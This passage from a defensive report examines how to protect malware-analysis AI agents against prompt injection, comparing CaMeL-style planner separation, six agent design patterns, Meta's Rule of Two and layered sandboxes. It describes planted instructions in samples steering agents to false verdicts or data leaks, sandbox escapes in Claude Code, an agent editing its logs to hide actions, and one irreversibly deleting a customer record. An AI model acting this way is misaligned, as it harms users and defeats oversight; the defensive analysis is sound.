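Tool authorization limits what the planning model can do but still lets it read the attacker's text. Another approach keeps that text away from the planning model. Willison proposed a version of this in 2023, in which a privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted data, and a quarantined model reads the data but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops this into a full system. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. An ordinary software interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When a step involves reading untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as a value. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that each value carries labels for where it came from and who may read it, and the interpreter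 can check these labels against a policy before each tool call.

In the invoice case, the planner might write a program that lists the strings in sample 18, uses the quarantined model to extract any web address from them, and puts the address in the report. The lines addressed to an AI analyst could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but they couldn't add a step to the program, because the planner finished writing it before any model read them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks for agents, while completing about as many tasks as before.

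CaMeL's protection doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents and planted an instruction in a database. The first two agents handled the instruction as data, but one of them pasted a summary containing it into a request to the third. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and sent the data to an outsider. In a larger test across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% when the agents passed instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. The extra channel made the agents somewhat less useful, but the loss was smaller with stronger models. A triage agent that passes its findings to a clean-up agent could do the same, sending the hostile web address as a value that the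 clean-up agent's planner never reads.

### Why malware analysis resists a fixed plan

A planner has to know the steps in advance, which malware analysis seldom allows. *Reveree* (2026), which examines how agents fail at reverse engineering, calls the work inherently multi-step and iterative. The agent that examined the trojanized Chrome installer switched to an emulator because two unpackers had failed. A planner that couldn't see those failures could have switched only if its plan already included using an emulator when the unpackers failed.

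Standard tests don't reveal this drawback. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and they include useful instructions from third parties that the agent has to follow. CaMeL completed none of them. *AutoDojo* (2026) repeats the figures, which are zero for usefulness and zero for successful attacks with every model tested. The perfect security score means little here, because an agent that does nothing can't be hijacked. *AutoDojo* adds that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each group of tasks, and *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) attributes the failure to CaMeL's inability to handle tasks that develop over several turns.

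Shopping and office work aren't malware analysis, and I would not carry the exact zero over.

 

Several designs try to recover some flexibility. FIDES, a relative of CaMeL, plans one step at a time but hides the tools' output from the planner. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that FIDES needs extra turns when it uses a quarantined model to process untrusted data. In *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), the planner receives only handles to untrusted values and must have a value endorsed before using it. In one test, a forum post gave a download address with a typing error in the user name, and the address failed the check because the model had memorized a different one. This works for well-known software, but no model has memorized the correct contents of new malware.

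*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) kept the fixed plan but made it much larger. The planner writes branches for everything that might appear on the screen, so each task takes about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add a step, but could use a fake button or pop-up to send the agent down a branch already in the plan. A malware author could similarly make a file look as if it needed a particular unpacker.

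The first steps of triage are predictable enough for such a plan: identify the file, unpack it if the format is known, and list its strings. Later steps depend on what the code turns out to do.

### Six patterns for limiting an agent

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from a stricter principle than Santos-Grueiro's. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build agents that follow this principle and apply them to ten cases. None of the cases is malware analysis, so the last column here is an inference.

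| Pattern | How it works | Fit to malware analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | Can start a standard scan but can't investigate |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Suits the first steps of triage |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | Suits sorting many files or functions |
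| Dual LLM | The planner handles untrusted values by name, without reading them | Suits handing over findings, but the planner can't study the code |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a whole program in advance, as in CaMeL | Suits routine cases with predictable branches |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's text before the model writes its answer | Little help, since the hostile text comes from the sample |

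Map-reduce is the most promising of these for large programs. The harness could give each decompiled function to a separate model that has no tools and must choose a label from a short list, such as "network", "passwords" or "neither". Planted text could then get its own function mislabelled but couldn't affect the labels on the others. The drawback is that each model gets only one function, and malware often spreads its behaviour over several.

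Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found similar drawbacks in their own cases. A database agent that never reads its query results can't judge whether they answer the question. The safest design they consider for a coding agent lets it see third-party code only as a strictly formatted description, with method names limited to, for example, 30 characters. They recommend combining patterns, and doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable guarantees.

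### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a quicker test for a whole design. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three properties should at least have supervision, such as a person's approval. A malware-analysis agent always has the first property, so without supervision the team has to choose between the other two.

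The invoice agent fails the test because it reads the sample and can also read and write the company's case records. The team could split the work into two sessions. In the first, the agent explores the sample freely with its approved tools, in a virtual machine that holds nothing private. The harness then passes a few checked fields to a second session, which can write to the case records but never sees the sample's text. The agent can still choose each step based on earlier results, as malware analysis requires, because the separation applies only at the handover.

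Meta warns that satisfying the rule isn't sufficient and calls it a supplement to least privilege. The rule also doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answer, which Meta lists among the less serious outcomes. That is reasonable for a travel assistant, one of Meta's examples, but an attacker targeting a mail filter may only want a false verdict, and an agent can give one while obeying the rule in every session.

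## How should the tools and the agent be sandboxed?

Fixed rules can refuse a bad tool request, but they can't help once a permitted call has passed a hostile file to a vulnerable unpacker. The sandbox around the unpacker then determines what the attacker can reach. In the invoice case, the agent and all its tools share one disposable virtual machine, so an attacker who takes over a tool can also reach the agent.

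### Separate sandboxes for tools and agent

An unpacker handles bytes that the attacker chose. It needs the file, some memory and somewhere to write the result. The agent's process doesn't have to parse the file, but it holds the analyst's instructions, the session's history and any notes from earlier cases. It also has to reach the model, which usually runs on a provider's servers, so it needs a network connection and often a credential. An attacker in control of the unpacker would want the connection and the credential most.

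If the tools and the agent share a sandbox, an attacker who exploits a bug in the unpacker can steal the agent's credential, as could have happened with the keys RuboCop inherited at CodeRabbit. The attacker could also rewrite the history that the model reads next. With separate sandboxes, the attacker's code runs on a machine that holds little besides the attacker's own file. The agent's sandbox limits the damage when the tools work properly but their output misleads the model. A misled agent can still send tool requests and write a report, but it has no shell on any important machine.

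The authorization rules, provenance records and logs should be kept outside both sandboxes, in a separate part of the harness called the control service here, because an agent that can edit its own log can hide what it did. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government agencies recommend isolating agents in enclaves that have no write access to logs and holding any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

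### A design for the invoice case

The table gives one possible design, with invented limits.

| | Tool sandbox | Agent sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One sample | One case |
| Input | The sample, read-only | The analyst's instructions and the tools' results |
| Secrets | None | None, or one that expires with the case |
| Network | None, or a simulated one | Only the model and the control service |
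| Limits | 60 seconds, 1 GB of memory, 500 MB of output | A fixed number of calls and a total time |
| What may leave | Fixed fields and numbered files | Tool requests and a structured report |

When the agent asks to unpack sample 17, the control service checks the request and starts a new environment from a clean disk image that contains the unpacker and little else. It attaches the sample read-only under a neutral name, so the name its author chose never reaches the unpacker. The unpacker can write only to one empty folder. When the unpacker finishes or reaches a limit, the control service collects the result, stores it as sample 18, and destroys the environment.

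Sample 18 then gets its own environment, even though it came out of sample 17. If the packed file took over the unpacker, the attacker's code disappears with the first environment and can't interfere with Ghidra's analysis of sample 18. Tools that examine the same sample one after another still share an environment, so the first could corrupt the results of the second. A team worried about this can start a new environment for every call, which adds some start-up time.

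Secrets can leak into the tool sandbox through inherited environment variables, and many cloud machines can also fetch credentials from a local address without a password. The agent's sandbox does not need to store a key if the control service adds the key to each request on its way to the model. If an agent must hold a credential, the six agencies recommend one that expires when the job is complete.

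Unpackers and decompilers work without a network, but a password stealer run for observation may do nothing until it has contacted its server. A simulated network answers the stealer's requests with invented replies. The stealer then sends decoy passwords to what appears to be the attacker's address, and the team records the address and the message while the attacker receives nothing.

Some malware expects a particular reply and stops if it gets the wrong one. An analyst, not the agent, should then decide whether to allow a real connection from a separate laboratory machine. The six agencies list outgoing network traffic among the actions worth delaying for a person's approval.

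### Limits on time, memory and output

Tool output needs its own size limit because a small archive can expand to many times its size. A mail filter may accept a 10 MB archive because that is an ordinary size for an attachment, even though extracting it would produce 10 GB. With a 500 MB output limit, the control service stops the extraction at 500 MB. It has to count the bytes as the tool writes them because the attacker controls the size declared in the archive.

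An archive can also contain other archives that each stay under the limit. If a case allows ten extractions of up to 500 MB each, the agent could fill 5 GB, so the case also needs a total limit, perhaps 2 GB.

The agent has to report when a run reaches a limit. A program that waits 61 seconds before doing anything shows nothing in a 60-second sandbox, and a pipeline that records this as "no suspicious behaviour" lets the attacker choose the verdict. The control service should return "stopped at the time limit", and the verdict rules should not count that as evidence that the file is harmless.

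Text sent to the model needs a much lower size limit than stored files, since even a few megabytes of strings would crowd out the analyst's instructions.

Isolation software doesn't necessarily set any of these limits. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, gVisor, one of the products compared below, relies on the host's controls to protect against resource exhaustion, and its developers expect operators to apply network rules separately.

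### The cost of a fresh environment

Creating and destroying an environment for every sample may sound extravagant. Suppose the company examines 20,000 samples a day and each occupies an environment for 65 seconds, of which 60 are analysis and five are starting and deleting the environment. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average number of environments in use is

20,000 × 65 / 86,400 ≈ 15

Without the extra five seconds, the answer would be about 14. Starting afresh each time therefore costs the company roughly one more environment.

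The company would need more environments than the average during busy hours. If half of the day's samples arrived within four hours, it would need about 45 environments during that time, or some messages would have to wait. At 2 GB each, those 45 would need 90 GB of memory, which a single server can provide. At this scale, memory isn't a good reason to choose weaker isolation, though it is a real constraint for a cloud company that runs many thousands of workloads.

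### Getting results out safely

Output from the tool sandbox should be restricted as tightly as input to it. For an unpacking request, the sandbox returns a status from a short list, the detected format and the output file. The control service measures the file and computes its hash itself, and it rejects any value of the wrong type or length. Strings and decompiled code don't fit these fields, so they are passed on as length-limited text, with control characters removed and a label marking them as content from the sample.

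When the control service collects files, it should copy only ordinary ones and refuse links, which can redirect it to another location. It shouldn't preview or parse anything. It should store each file under a number and keep the original name only as data. A file called AGENTS.md in an archive then becomes "sample 21", so a coding agent that someone later starts nearby won't load it as instructions.

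The extracted password stealer then has to stay inert. The control service can encrypt it, store it without execute permission, and keep it where no preview or search-indexing software will read it. The case record holds only the sample's number and hash. A colleague who needs the sample requests it by number, and the control service delivers it to another disposable environment instead of the colleague's laptop. If the company must send the sample to an antivirus maker, a password-protected archive keeps most accidental double-clicks from running it and most automatic software from opening it on the way.

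### Containers, gVisor and small virtual machines

A sandbox's strength depends largely on what it shares with the host, the real machine it runs on. When a program needs something outside its own memory, such as a file, it sends the kernel a request called a system call. A bug in how the kernel handles one of these calls may give a program control of the whole machine.

A container restricts what a program can see and which system calls it can make, but it relies on the host's kernel to enforce those restrictions. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, describe a containerized program as "only one system call away from host compromise". They point out that a system-call filter must be tailored to a particular program to give much protection, because a general-purpose filter must allow most calls. A malware laboratory with 200 tools would have to write many filters or accept a loose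 one.

gVisor puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary program and reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that prevents most memory errors. If a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own table, and the host's kernel never receives the request. Other requests do require help from the host, but the Sentry makes those calls itself, from a restricted set, and never passes the program's own call through. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host's kernel, and the two share no code. The drawback is that a tool won't work if it needs a kernel feature that the Sentry lacks.

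A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on emulated hardware. Software called a hypervisor handles the few events that cross into the host. gVisor's developers call virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, but note that each one must reserve memory in advance and boot a whole operating system.

Elsewhere in their documentation, the developers are less willing to rank the two. They argue that a virtual machine is only as safe as the parts of the host it exposes, and that code that emulates hardware can be more complex than a system call. This is a reason to prefer small virtual machines, which leave out most emulated devices.

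| | What separates a sample from the host's kernel | What it still shares with the host |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Restrictions that the host's kernel enforces | The kernel and the processor |
| gVisor | A second kernel written in a safer language | A restricted set of system calls, any attached files, and the processor |
| Small virtual machine | A complete second kernel on imitation hardware | The hypervisor, a few imitation devices, and the processor |

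All of them share the processor, and some attacks, known as side channels, extract data through the processor's behaviour. gVisor doesn't protect against these. A virtual machine may not either, since a program in one virtual machine can exploit L1TF, an older processor flaw, to attack another on the same core. The usual precautions are installing the processor maker's updates and keeping machines that run malware separate from machines that hold secrets. gVisor can let several sandboxes use the same host memory for a shared file, which saves space, but gVisor's *Resource Model* warns that this doesn't rule out side channels.

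In the invoice case, the choice also depends on the task. gVisor reproduces Linux, so it can contain a Linux unpacker that reads a Windows program, but running the Windows password stealer requires a Windows virtual machine. gVisor's default mode also works inside a virtual machine, so a cautious team could give each sample a small virtual machine and run the Linux tools under gVisor inside it.

Industry opinion is similar. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises what companies told NIST, the US standards agency, about securing agents. The controls they recommended most often were least privilege, isolation, and supervision while the agent runs. Cognition AI, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued for virtual machines over containers. The filings are opinions rather than test results, and some of the companies sell security products.

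### Sandboxes have flaws too

Milanov and Khlaaf expected people to respond to their Friendly Fire attack by recommending a sandbox. In the AI Now Institute's account of the attack, they argue that sandboxes can't be impermeable, since an attacker who can run code inside one can identify it and then exploit its flaws. Friendly Fire didn't attempt this, but they cite two flaws in Claude Code's own sandbox.

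NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* classes one of them as a link-following flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.64. The other was a failure to protect a settings file, which was fixed in version 2.1.2, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026). Both fixes came before version 2.1.116, the oldest that Milanov and Khlaaf tested, so neither flaw would have let their program escape the sandbox. But such flaws keep appearing. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), from late July, describes another escape from Claude Code's sandbox, through confusion over file paths.

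All three flaws arose where code inside the sandbox could affect files that Claude Code later handled outside it. A coding agent can't easily avoid this because its job is to change the user's project, but an unpacker doesn't need to change anything on the host. In the design above, the unpacker has no shared writable folder, the control service refuses links, and every environment starts from a clean image. The Claude Code flaws are therefore weaker evidence against that design than against sandboxes on developers' laptops. But virtual machines have had serious flaws too, and gVisor's developers mention one that affected the Xen hypervisor.

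A better test of the design is to assume an escape and ask what the attacker would gain. An attacker who broke out of gVisor would be in a small virtual machine with one sample, no secrets and no network connection. If they also broke out of the virtual machine, they would reach the host, which runs the environments for other samples, and might read another customer's file or falsify a result. The host should therefore hold no case records or company credentials, have no open route to the company's network, and be reset to a clean state regularly.

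To get that far, an attacker would need working exploits for the unpacker, gVisor and the virtual machine, all delivered in one file, with no connection through which to correct mistakes. A well-funded attacker might manage this, and AI Now is right that a sandbox guarantees nothing. Without a sandbox, though, the attacker would need only the unpacker exploit.

### What isolation can't repair

A sandbox does not stop a false verdict, because the verdict leaves in the normal way, as a correctly formatted report. If the mail filter then releases the invoice script to the clerk, the attacker has succeeded without needing to escape a sandbox.

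An attacker could also use a successful exploit to change the evidence. Suppose the packed program takes over the unpacker, can't escape the sandbox, and returns a harmless program in place of the real payload. The control service stores that program as sample 18, Ghidra decompiles it accurately, and the agent correctly reports that sample 18 is harmless, but none of these steps examined the real payload.

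A second unpacker with different code, running in its own environment, would probably expose the substitution, because the attacker would need a flaw in both. When several tools report the same string, their agreement is weak evidence that the attacker's text is true, as noted earlier, but good evidence that each tool read the file correctly. If only one unpacker can open the file, the team can run the packed original in a sandbox and check whether its behaviour matches the code in sample 18.

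Isolation also does little to keep data confidential if the model runs outside the team's own machines. A malicious document may contain a real customer's invoice that the attacker stole and reused. The agent's sandbox blocks traffic to everything except the model and the control service, but the agent has to send the document's text to the model to analyze it. A team that can't accept this needs to run the model on its own machines or use a provider whose contract covers such data.

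### Should defenders use such agents at all?

AI Now's advice goes well beyond recommending better isolation. It addresses organisations with safety-critical operations and advises them not to let any agent read untrusted data if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can execute arbitrary code.
- The agent can reach security-critical environments, which include its own host machine, its configuration files and remote services.
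- An automated system processes the agent's output without sanitising it, or the output informs decisions critical to security or safety.

The agent in the invoice case started with a shell and write access to the case records, so it met the first two conditions. The separate sandboxes and fixed operations remove the shell and most of the write access. They can't remove the last condition, because the agent's verdict helps decide whether a hostile email reaches a clerk. AI Now Institute's summary of the research advises against agentic AI "in sensitive contexts such as cyber defense". Read literally, this advice rules out malware triage by any agent, including one with no tools.

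Milanov and Khlaaf also reject human approval as a compromise, because they expect people who approve an agent's actions to become tired and trusting, which fits the evidence from Claude Code's users. They reject restricting the agent too, arguing that this defeats its purpose because its more restrictive modes need an operator present throughout. That argument is less convincing for malware analysis. It assumes that an agent without a shell needs a person to approve every command, but such an agent can request "unpack sample 17" all night with nobody present.

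Others, including Mahammadli of Polygraf AI in comments to ITPro, don't think the risks rule out defensive use. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, makes a fuller case for it, within limits, in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026). The agency argues that attackers are using AI to work faster and at greater scale, and that defenders who depend on manual processes will struggle to keep up.

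The directorate's conditions for this include sandboxing, restricted scope and execution limits. It would allow autonomous actions only if they are narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible. It also tells organisations to check AI output against evidence, and to take precautions against prompt injection when they feed logs and other artefacts into AI systems. They should test a tool in their own environment, including with malicious activity, and know how they would carry on if it failed.

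Much of this disagreement depends on what would happen to the files without the agent. An agent that replaces an analyst who would have read the decompiled code gives attackers a new way to obtain a false verdict. But if the agent examines files nobody had time for, even an unreliable one may find malware the company would otherwise have missed. Project Ire's low recall in its harder test looks better by that standard, because Microsoft's other automated tools couldn't classify those files.

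The benefit is easiest to defend if the agent can raise suspicion but not lower it. In the invoice case, the agent could hold a message that the other checks had passed, but its "harmless" verdict could not release a message that they had held. An attacker who misled the agent would then be no better off than against a company without one, except perhaps in being able to cause false alarms. This protection fails if analysts start to skip files that the agent has called harmless, because the verdict then lowers suspicion in practice.

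### What governments advise

Six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published the joint guidance on 1 May 2026 (NCSC-NZ, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, 2026). They accept that organisations will use agents, but say they should use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest first asking whether a simpler solution would do. Until standards and tests improve, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

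This supports using agents within tight limits rather than AI Now's near-ban. For an agent with access to critical infrastructure, the agencies and AI Now would give much the same advice.

The agencies don't state whether malware triage counts as low-risk. One of their examples is close to the invoice case: a prompt injection in a phishing email causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The risk probably depends on the step. Unpacking a file in an environment that lasts only a minute is easily reversible, but releasing a held email can't be undone once the clerk has opened the attachment.

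The agencies jointly recommend redundant agents that check each other's outputs, but this fits malware analysis badly because two agents that read the same planted text may well make the same mistake. A log of what the program did in a sandbox would be a better check. The agencies present their recommendations as good practice, without experiments that measure how much each one reduces the risk.

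Advice was still cautious in August, when the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This followed an incident in which an agent carrying out a user's request removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo it. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the directorate wants organisations to give an agent more autonomy only as their confidence and their means of checking it grow.

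A company with the invoice agent could follow that advice by first testing the agent on samples that analysts have already judged, including some with planted text, and comparing its verdicts with theirs. If the results were good, the agent could help decide which waiting samples an analyst should examine first, while a person still checked a random selection of the low-priority ones. After that, it could hold suspicious messages without approval, since an analyst can release a message held by mistake, but it could not release messages itself.
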